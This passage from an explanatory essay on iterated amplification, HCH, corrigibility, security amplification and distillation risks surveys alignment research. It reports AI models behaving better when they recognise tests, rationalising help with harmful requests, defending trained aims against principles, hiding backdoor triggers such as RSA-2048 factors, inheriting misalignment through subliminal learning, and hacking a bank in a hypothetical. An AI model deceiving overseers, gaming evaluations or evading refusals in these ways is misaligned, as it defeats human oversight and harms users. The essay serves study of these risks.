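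A mistake in H's method can therefore spread through X's answers without disrupting training. Suppose H's program left out the extra step for odd powers and computed σ^(2k+1)(x) as σ^k(σ^k(x)). X would learn to treat three shuffles as two, and six, which H computes as three and then three more, as four. X would end up treating every number of shuffles as the largest power of two that doesn't exceed it. In the eight-card example, X would say that the card from position 1 is back at 1 after twelve shuffles, when it is actually at 2. The training curves could look just as good as before, and further rounds would leave the answers unchanged.

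A bug in a Go program's search could also teach the network bad moves. But the network's value estimates would still be trained on who won each game, and anyone could expose the weakness by having the program play a stronger opponent.

### When is a fixed point correct?

In iterated amplification, X is at a fixed point if, for every question Q,

X(Q) = Amplify^H(X)(Q)

where Amplify^H(X) stands for H working with copies of X. X then has nothing left to learn from this teacher.

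Permutation powering has exactly one fixed point. Looking up single shuffles determines the answers for powers 2 and 3, which determine the answers for 4 to 7, and so on up to 63. If H's method is correct, so is the fixed point.

This argument works only if the subquestions get smaller and end in something H can look up. Suppose the overseer of the dinner plan answers "Is korma free of nuts?" by asking X whether people with nut allergies usually eat it. If she then answers the second question by asking X whether korma is free of nuts, "yes" to both and "no" to both are each fixed points. The loop could settle on either, depending on X's initial answers, and running more rounds wouldn't show which was right.

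Circular questions can still work if H can tell better answers from worse ones, as it can in the shortest-path task. To find the first step of a route from x to y, H asks X the same question and sometimes also picks a random neighbour of x as an alternative. H checks that each candidate is next to x, and if both are, it asks X for their distances to y and returns the closer one. This can work even if X's first guesses are poor, because H keeps offering alternatives and can look up which points are connected.

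In expert iteration, a fixed point is the best possible policy if the values are exact and the search considers every alternative. With approximate values and a limited search, the fixed point may be a policy with mistakes the search can't find. Game results still constrain the policy, but only in positions that arise in training games.

A loop with a reliable checker can also stop improving. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model that repeatedly trains on whichever of its own answers pass a reward check. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, which gives it more data for the next round, but the gains eventually level off. They also prove that moving from easy to hard tasks gives better guarantees than a fixed mixture, under certain conditions on the starting model, the difficulty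 of the tasks and the number of samples. *ReSAIL* found that repeated self-distillation didn't guarantee continued improvement either.

### How can a goal be implicit?

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the implicit objective with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H could ask copies of X to compare the costs, look for risks, and work out which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Each of these questions can be split further, for example by comparing building and maintenance costs separately.

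Suppose one design would save commuters ten minutes a day but close a street market during three years of building work. The other would save six minutes and leave the market open. Copies of X can estimate the time saved and the length of the building work, but H has to decide whether the extra four minutes are worth closing the market. If H makes similar choices in thousands of other comparisons, X learns to rank designs as H would, without anyone having to assign a numerical value to the market.

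Christiano and colleagues point out that if there were an external measure of a good transit system, nobody would need a human to split the question into smaller ones. An AI could instead search for whatever method best predicted the measure.

Iterated amplification has no written reward for a system to exploit, but it also has no independent standard for checking H's choices. If H consistently forgets people who travel at night, X learns to leave them out too, and its answers still count as correct in training.

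H's control over the goal also becomes less direct as training goes on. Most of X's training data come from H′, so X learns H′'s version of H's judgements. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated X to suggest subquestions itself and help weigh considerations. The goal would then depend partly on X's judgement and on whether deliberation preserves a model's aims.

### Can people solve problems in pieces?

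The scheme assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this assumption is modest. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Companies and research groups often do better than individuals despite such problems.

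But people in a company usually know what the whole project is for, whereas a copy of X may see only its own subquestion. The research organisation Ought ran experiments to test how well people can work under that restriction.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans ran from September to November 2018. They had 103 volunteer programmers work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each programmer had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier ones, then handed over to someone new. The programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

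The 48 hours come to 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, so the relay was probably much less efficient. However, they didn't run a proper comparison, the players had little practice, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code. The problem was so large that nobody found the mistake in ten minutes. One participant said later that reading the notes sometimes took the whole turn. Players made progress more easily when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A relay also differs from Christiano's scheme because players inherit a growing pile of notes, while a copy of X receives one question and returns one answer.

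Ought (2020) tested something closer to the scheme, but asked people to judge arguments rather than solve problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotes, or with subclaims each backed by quotes. A second expert added quotes against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

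The experiment collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims.

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotes | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, so the structured arguments helped a little. But judges disagreed widely, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates after seeing the results, separately for each row of the table. With another reasonable setting, accuracy for the most detailed arguments was only 59 per cent. The difference between 65 and 69 per cent could easily be chance with 49 arguments, and Ought doesn't claim that adding subclaims helped.

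Some of the errors suggest a limit on decomposition itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that the writer meant immature adults, but the clues were too scattered for a short quote to contain them. Other errors came from steps that were still too complicated. Ought expected larger trees of smaller steps to help but didn't test any. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and said he couldn't find a later update.

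### What have language models added?

Ought later moved to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a workflow in which a person inspects the model's steps, finds where they go wrong and improves how the task is split. Its best method scored 69 per cent on a sample of questions about research papers. The team had developed that method on questions about how many people took part in each stage of a study, where it also performed best, so the approach seems to transfer to some extent.

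*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from an OpenAI team that included Christiano, applied decomposition to whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. For individual steps, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data for whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

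As in permutation powering, better work on small pieces helped with larger ones. More training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up. But only about 5 per cent of the book summaries were as good as human ones, and the model's summaries often left out important details or missed the wider context. In one version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, two of the eight sentences were about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, and none mentioned the 2008 election. Wu and colleagues kept the splitting procedure in the finished system, so they didn't test whether a model could learn to summarise a book in one step.

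Separating subquestions can make a model's answers easier to check, but it may also reduce accuracy. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model related to Claude 1.3. With a few worked examples and no written reasoning, it got 79.7 per cent right. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised this to 86.0 per cent. When each question was split into parts, the model scored 85.6 per cent if it answered all the parts in one conversation and 81.8 per cent if it answered each part in a separate conversation.

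Most of the loss therefore seems to come from hiding the context. The results also depended on the kind of question. On questions that need several facts, separate conversations scored 83.0 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for the worked examples alone. On elementary science questions, separate conversations scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 88.0 per cent for the worked examples.

In return, using separate conversations made the written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6 per cent of the time with separate conversations and 9.6 per cent with ordinary reasoning. Misleading hints in the question, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer, reduced accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 11.3. The model dates from 2023, so the differences may not be the same size in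 current models.

Decomposition can work at a very large scale for tasks that divide cleanly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks. Their system solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It gave each move to fresh calls of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.

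It succeeded because calls voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead. If each call is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p is 0.999. With a single call per move, the chance of finishing without an error is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent.

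The formula assumes that errors are independent, and voting makes things worse when most calls share the same mistake. If p is 0.4, a lead of three picks the right answer only 23 per cent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by throwing away replies that were very long or badly formatted, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. They supplied the strategy and the division into moves, so the experiment shows that a model can reliably carry out a good decomposition, but not that it can find one.

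None of these tests involved training a new model to reproduce the combined answers and then repeating the process. Zhang and Parkes did this for addition, using a language model with 582 million parameters. They first used a program to teach it sums of up to six digits, both directly and by a written method that removes one digit from each number and leaves a smaller sum. After that, the model received no correct answers. It used the written method on sums one digit longer than those it had mastered, learned to give the results directly, and then repeated the process with the next length.

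The model learned to add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent at 30 digits, 52 per cent at 32 and zero from 35 onwards. Training stopped because errors built up in the data, and it would have stopped sooner if the model had not checked its own work. For each sum, the model made five guesses, after one to five steps of the written method, and took the majority answer. It also solved the sum with the two numbers swapped, and the program discarded the pair if the answers differed.

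These checks need no answer key, but they test only for consistency. A model that always failed to carry a one would give the same wrong answer in both orders, so the wrong sum would pass and go into the training data.

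## Does longer deliberation preserve a model's aims?

Christiano's proof by induction requires that neither step of a round damages the model's aims. For the amplification step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The starting model is close enough to aligned.
2. Each time the overseer calls the model, it makes an honest effort to help with the question in front of it.
3. A whole that consists of such calls also tries to do what the overseer wants.
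4. Thinking longer therefore makes the model more able without changing its aims.

Whether the starting model is aligned depends on how its developers trained it. The claim that helpful calls to the model combine into a helpful system is more doubtful, because a system often lacks the properties of its parts.

Christiano conceded early on that some ways of using more computation would fail. When he compared his scheme with AlphaGo Zero, he wrote that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. For example, if a bus company wants the plan that leads to the fewest complaints, a search limited to timetables might find better connections, but a search over everything the company could do would also find that closing the complaints office would reduce complaints to zero. Every evaluation in that broader search could accurately answer "How many complaints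 would this lead to?", and the resulting plan would still not improve the bus service.

He hoped that longer deliberation would be different because the model would judge each option by what the overseer wants rather than by a fixed score. If a model already wants, in some sense, to be aligned, more time to think might make it both smarter and more aligned.

### A person who can consult copies of the same arrangement

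In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes an idealised form of longer deliberation. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In effect he consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is a recursive acronym of the title:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put further questions to HCH

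This is the fixed point iterated amplification would reach if Hugh were the overseer and every student copied its teacher perfectly. If Hugh asks ten questions and each copy asks ten more, for three levels, then 1,111 people work on one problem (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), though none has to work for longer than a day.

Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition so far of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. He hoped that a system built this way would be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it and would stay true to Hugh's judgement, but he didn't know whether either would hold. There is also a tradeoff between capability and faithfulness. If Hugh is guarded and refuses to consider strange questions, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but will get less done.

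A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that the definition of HCH, which refers to itself, probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. Starting with Hugh, the human in the scheme, answering alone and then adding one level of consultation at a time gives a definite answer at every depth, but the answers may not converge as the depth grows.

### Corrigibility as an easier target

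HCH is only as good as the group of Hughs inside it, and a large group's values could drift away from those of any member. Christiano thinks this drift would be manageable mainly because of a property he calls corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he applies the word to AI systems that help people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing and keep control of their resources. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for a system that doesn't resist being switched off.

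He argues that corrigibility is easier to learn than human values as a whole. A model doesn't need a detailed theory of ethics to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Smarter models should also be better at making such predictions.

This works only if the model accepts correction because its overseer wants it to. Suppose a household assistant instead lets its owner replace it because it thinks a replacement would be better for the household. Once its idea of what is good for the household differs slightly from the owner's, it has a reason to resist. Christiano thinks a small difference in values would make such a system and its overseer adversaries.

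His central claim is that approximately corrigible systems tend to become more so. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences lasts or grows, whereas a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences poorly, but it knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. If the dinner-planning model overestimates how much a family cares about price, a corrigible version would tell the family that it was guessing and make the mistake easy to correct.

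Christiano calls the region where this happens a basin of attraction. A system that starts anywhere inside it moves towards the same acceptable outcome, so developers don't have to get its initial values exactly right. The same would apply to a group of copies, which will keep trying to notice and correct drift in its values as long as the drift isn't large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

Christiano himself says the argument is informal. He grants that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that his argument mostly covers situations like those in training. Measurement is also a problem, because an overseer can see that a system stopped when she pressed the button, but not why. Training might therefore reward a system that complies for reasons of its own.

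Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people and then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level. Christiano replied that the principle would be part of how the system reasoned rather than something it examined. Both were predictions about systems that didn't exist in 2017.

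### Can aligned parts make a misaligned whole?

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the idea that combining helpful model calls produces a helpful system. He started from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating symbols. The room as a whole produces sensible replies in Chinese. If someone sends in a note asking what to order at a restaurant, the reply won't reflect the tastes of the person inside, because that person doesn't know the note is about food.

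A large office of kind and honest clerks could be in the same position. Each clerk follows a rule such as "if the card says 1, write 0 and pass it to the left". Together they might be running a payroll or planning an attack, and their kindness doesn't affect the outcome because none of them can tell which they are doing.

Yudkowsky thought that iterated amplification could turn into such an office. He imagined copies that start the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no everyday equivalent. If no copy ever understands the method, they can succeed only by carrying out a computation that none of them follows. They also can't tell whether the method is being used well or badly, so their good intentions don't influence it.

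Christiano agreed that a system isn't aligned just because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever maximises a score. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. This replaces the original premise with the narrower claim that a whole serves the overseer if its parts do and if they work together without harmful optimisation. He conceded that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that the scheme would then have achieved nothing.

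He thought the disagreement was really about how far people can divide difficult thinking into parts. He wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's experiments, described in the previous section, show that people find it hard to divide thinking this way, but the experiments measured success at the task, not whose aims the group served.

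Questions that look harmless can also lead to harmful optimisation. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of an overseer who asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is only a guess, but the second question is asked as if it were complete. If the user might object to the resulting plan, a version that stops the user from objecting would score higher against the description.

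In a later discussion with Wei Dai, a computer scientist who examined the scheme closely, Christiano suggested asking what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values. Suppose the dinner model estimates an 80 per cent chance that a family wants the cheapest plan. If cheapness were all that mattered, the best action would be to order the food immediately. But given that the guess could be wrong, it may be better to ask the family first, which takes a minute and avoids a one-in-five chance of buying the wrong food.

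Christiano also warned that a group selects among the ideas and habits that circulate in it. A note that persuades every reader to pass it on will spread whether or not it helps anyone, and over a long computation the patterns that spread best could come to pursue ends of their own. He thought that making the group more secure would probably solve this problem. He worried more about badly chosen questions, because good sense isn't enough to avoid them. The overseer has to know which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, and Christiano admitted that there was no adequate theory of this yet.

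### What people miss when they see only a small piece

Wei Dai also questioned whether people can be corrigible when each sees only a small piece of a task. He began with the example of a translator who speaks French and English. The translator can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, because they can use the knowledge only when they see the sentence. If each copy of the translator sees a single word, the group loses most of that knowledge and has to rely on a dictionary.

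Christiano accepts this loss. He says that enough splitting in effect replaces the scheme's human overseer with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still solve hard problems by learning from outside sources, including human experts.

Dai replied that people may lose their grasp of corrigibility in the same way they may lose their French. To help a user responsibly, a person forms an idea of who the user is and what they mean, weighs the request against the user's values, and tries to keep the user in control. Much of this relies on knowledge that people can't put into words.

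Suppose someone asks for a plan that covers when an elderly neighbour leaves her flat, which other residents are out at that time, and how quickly a locksmith can open her type of door. Anyone who read the whole request would suspect a burglary, but a copy of the model asked only how long it takes to open a certain lock would have no reason to. Separate copies could also take an ambiguous sentence too literally and miss its other meaning.

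The group could try to learn what it lacks from people outside, but Dai thought the same problem would arise with them. If the system shows an outside expert a lot of material, some of it might manipulate the expert, and the system would then learn from corrupted judgement. If it shows the expert only small pieces, the expert can't use all their knowledge either. He concluded that the system had no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

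Christiano replied by distinguishing mistakes from deliberate deception. Dai had imagined asking an AI to make him some money, and the AI hacking into his bank undetected because it didn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano calls this a failure of competence, and would consider it incorrigible only if the AI had hidden its actions to avoid correction. He expects a competent system to avoid such mistakes, and he doesn't think a single one would push a system out of the basin of corrigibility.

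This fits his definition of alignment, which allows for honest mistakes. It is less reassuring about safety, because mistakes get corrected only if someone notices them, and dividing a task finely makes them harder to notice. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that separating subquestions reduced a model's accuracy on exam-style questions, but they did not test whether it also made the model worse at recognising a dangerous request.

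### Security amplification

Christiano split tasks so finely because some inputs, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work, might make even a well-meaning person misbehave every time. Combining several copies helps against random lapses by one of them, which Christiano treats separately as reliability amplification, but it doesn't help if they share a weakness and would all be persuaded by the same argument. Security amplification is his term for combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

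The idea is that nobody in the group reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack. The group splits a complex question into simpler ones, and keeps splitting those until they are too simple to be dangerous. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than one that works on an individual. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano suggests imagining a person who picks questions at random, using any strategy that isn't deliberately harmful. If μ(Q) is the probability that this person picks question Q, the complexity of Q is

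k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A question that would come up once in a thousand picks has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that would come up once in a million has about 20. Half the time, the person picks a question at random, works out the subquestions needed to answer it, and chooses one of those. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of picking a particular subquestion Q′ is at least

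μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that could lead to Q′.

Suppose N is 16, so that 2N is 32. If 1,000 equally likely questions could lead to the same subquestion, that subquestion is at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as each of them, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. If only ten questions could lead to it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. Splitting is sure to reduce complexity only if nobody who saw the subquestion could guess the original question with a probability above one in 32, which means that each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

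The basic questions also have to be safe. Christiano estimates that a person who looked at one random question every 30 seconds, full time, would get through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would get through 2 million. He expects a deliberate search to find harmful questions ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which makes it practical to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. If the search found nothing, the simplest attack would probably have a complexity of at least 27 bits.

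Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). Nobody knows whether a group could do sophisticated reasoning using only questions below the real threshold. Christiano also says his measure of complexity can't be the right one. He later added that meta-execution, his specific procedure for splitting questions, can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

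Security amplification makes Dai's problem worse, because the information that each subquestion must leave out to make the group secure is the same context that people need to recognise a harmful task. It also offers little protection if the copies can together carry out any computation, because an attacker could then write a harmful program into the input and have them run it one harmless step at a time.

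### How Go corrects a search for the wrong thing

Alex Mennen, a contributor to online discussions of iterated amplification, used Go to separate a player's aims from its ability. He called a Go program aligned if it is trying to win, however badly it plays. A program could also be very capable without being aligned. For example, its network might rate positions more or less arbitrarily while a powerful search steered the game towards the highly rated ones. The program would then be skilful at reaching those positions, whether or not they helped it win.

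This can happen to AlphaGo Zero on a small scale. Suppose move X leads to a lost position that the network values at 0.9, while move Y leads to a position it correctly values at 0.3. A search that looks at each position once will choose X. A wider search can make matters worse, because the more positions it considers, the more likely it is to find one that the network has badly overrated.

A deeper search may find the mistake. The first simulation through move X returns 0.9. If the next nine follow the opponent's best reply and reach positions that the network correctly rates at −0.8, the average for X falls to −0.63, and the search switches to move Y. But the network may also overrate those later positions, in which case the program plays X and loses. Training on that result then corrects the estimate for future games.

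Mennen concluded that amplification through search improves both a Go program's ability and its alignment. The training step reduces both, but by less than the search improves them, so the loop as a whole works. He proposed the same standard for iterated amplification, where training may do some damage to a model's aims provided that the next round of amplification can repair it.

AlphaGo Zero's record supports this for Go. It doesn't show how much of the repair comes from search and how much from game results, because the program always used both.

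### What could do the correcting without a final result?

If the game in the example had no result, the program could still train its estimate for each position to match its estimates for later positions. This would help when the later estimates were more accurate. But if the network gave 0.9 to every position after move X, the estimates would already match, and training would not correct them even though the position was lost.

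In iterated amplification, the overseer can check answers by looking up facts, such as the ingredients of korma, and by comparing the replies to differently worded questions. Neither check is good at catching a mistake about what matters. Suppose every copy of the model gives slightly too much weight to price and too little to whether the children will enjoy the food. The prices and ingredients the copies list could all be correct, and their replies could agree with one another.

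A person then has to notice that the priorities are wrong. The overseer can notice if she sees enough of the reasoning, and the family can notice when the children refuse to eat. The family's complaints are an external signal much like the result of a game, but for the transit system such a signal might come years too late.

Yudkowsky made the same point with an imaginary Go program. Its network plays a little better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to start from the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second for longer, and repeats the process. Without game results, the program has only the evaluation it eventually settles on, which may not be very good. He concluded that amplification can work only if the model being amplified would become very smart by thinking for long enough.

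Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a serious problem because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think. Much of the safety case depends on whether he is right, and on whether copies of a model would reach the same answers as people.

### Evidence from reasoning models

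Nobody can run HCH, but researchers can use reasoning models to test a simpler form of longer deliberation, in which a single model writes out its thoughts before it acts. The results so far are mixed.

The most encouraging results come from a stress test published in 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking restrictions. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

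However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that they took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour under observation. The training also changed the models' dispositions, so the result doesn't show that extra thinking alone would have had this effect.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens when written principles conflict with a model's earlier training. They used reinforcement learning to give a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of several tendencies: complying with harmful requests, preferring safe or risky options, or preferring a reward now or a larger one later. They then gave the model principles that called for the opposite and told it to reason through them before answering.

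Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning became more strained. They played down the harm of what they were about to do, or reinterpreted the principles to support what training had rewarded. One model decided that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it provoked would lead to social change. Similarly, models trained to be either cautious or risk-seeking found reasons to stay that way when the principles asked for the opposite.

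To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated by the desired conclusion). One of them independently rated 50 examples from one setting, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's. Their method may have encouraged some of the rationalising, because in four of the five settings they told the model being tested to say which answer it thought was right before considering the principles. Without this instruction, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

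In one sense these models did preserve their aims while deliberating, since they used their reasoning to defend what reinforcement learning had taught them to pursue against the written instructions. This is the opposite of what should happen inside a basin of corrigibility, where a model would treat the conflict as a sign that it might need correcting. But nobody had trained these models to be corrigible, so the experiment mostly shows how much the result depends on starting with a model that is close enough to aligned. It also involved only one small model.

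Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar problem in reasoning models that developers had made by training existing models on benign mathematics, code or science problems. They compared openly available reasoning models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with the original models on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave unsafe answers less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 95 per cent for the reasoning models.

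In 20 to 60 per cent of those unsafe answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning included at least one step that justified answering instead of refusing. Such a step might assume that the user had a legitimate purpose or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the request suggested this. In more than 85 per cent of these cases, the reasoning had already identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the reasoning models also classified at least 95 per cent of the requests as unsafe, so the unsafe answers didn't result from a failure to recognise harm.

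The figures don't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because the original models and the reasoning models differ in their training as well as in how they answer. Many of the unsafe answers also came without any such excuse in the reasoning. To find a cause, Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of one 7-billion-parameter model. After training on reasoning problems, the model was already more inclined to comply before it wrote anything. In one example they followed sentence by sentence, the model represented the request as less harmful when it made excuses. When they artificially raised the represented harmfulness just after an excuse, the model could return to refusing. This is fairly direct evidence that what happens during deliberation can change whether the model complies.

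The problem also took only a small correction to fix, as one might hope if good behaviour has a broad basin around it. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data restored the earlier behaviour, producing a model that refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests in safety tests and kept its reasoning ability. But the correction came from the researchers, who noticed the problem and supplied the examples. The models had identified most of the requests as harmful in their own reasoning and then found a way to help anyway.

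## What can be lost when deliberation is distilled?

Even if an amplified model deliberated perfectly, the loop could still go wrong, because only what the student learns carries over to the next round. A student would be just as safe as its teacher if it gave the same output on every input, but training compares the two on only a limited sample of inputs, which many different networks fit about equally well. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, thought that making distillation safe was probably the hardest challenge for the whole approach.

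Even when every answer in the training data is good, the student can make mistakes on inputs that were rare in training. It can learn an aim that agrees with the teacher's only on the training data, or pick up traits of the teacher that nobody can see in the data. It can also lose the readable steps that led the teacher to its answers.

### Mistakes on rare inputs

The distillation loss is an average, so rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose a dinner-planning student matches its teacher on all but one in a million requests, and on that one it recommends satay to a family with a peanut allergy. If this mistake adds 10 to its loss on that request, its average loss rises by 0.00001, too little to notice.

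Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, estimated in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* how much reassurance a clean record gives. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on all n inputs so far and will meet m more in use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, and the new inputs resemble the old ones, the probability of at least one failure is

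m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 10,000 uses and about 50 per cent over the next million. A clean record is therefore reassuring only while people have used the model much less than its developers have tested it. The risk is far lower if a single failure does no lasting harm, because by the same reasoning the chance of two or more failures in those 10,000 uses is about one in 10,000.

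The calculation stops working once inputs in use differ from those in training, for example because an attacker is looking for one that fails.

### An aim that fits only the training data

Suppose the teacher keeps each week of dinners under £80, and every ingredient in the training data has a price. A student could learn to keep either the real cost or the sum of the listed prices below £80, and both aims produce the same plans in training. If the family's shop then leaves some prices off its list, a student that learned the second aim still plans well, but for the wrong aim. It counts the unpriced items as free and fills the week with expensive ones, such as lobster.

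Hubinger describes this as a case where a model's ability carries over to new situations but its objective doesn't. The hardest version to detect is a model that behaves well only in training. He uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains those factors, testers can't write an input that triggers the misbehavior, because they don't know the factors. If someone later published the factors, the model could easily check them. A much simpler trigger would be a date later than any in the training data.

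A model might also behave well only because it hasn't thought things through. Hubinger's example is a model that isn't deceptive now but would become deceptive if it had more time to consider its best strategy. This matters for amplification in particular because the next round gives the model that extra time.

### Traits in data that look harmless

A student can also pick up a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. All their main experiments followed the same procedure:

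1. They gave a language model a trait, either through its prompt or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset). This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher responded to prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a request to continue a list of numbers.
3. They removed any response that had the wrong format or might be connected to the trait.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining responses.

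In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano in a prompt that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This teacher model generated 30,000 number sequences, and after filtering, 10,000 were used to train a student model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

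Cloud and colleagues then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, so they trained GPT-4.1 this way to create a teacher. They removed every sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student answered neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged almost 10 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 per cent for students of teachers trained on harmless code.

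The effect also appeared with more typical training data than number sequences, namely written reasoning about school mathematics problems. Here the filter removed every wrong answer and anything GPT-4.1 rated as even slightly suspicious, which was 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's work. About 8 per cent of the student's answers to the neutral questions were still misaligned, and some recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity. Students of the other teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

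Several results count against the explanation that the data contained hints too subtle for the filters. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Most importantly, the trait didn't reliably pass between different models, though a readable message would be expected to. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

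### Why a shared starting point matters

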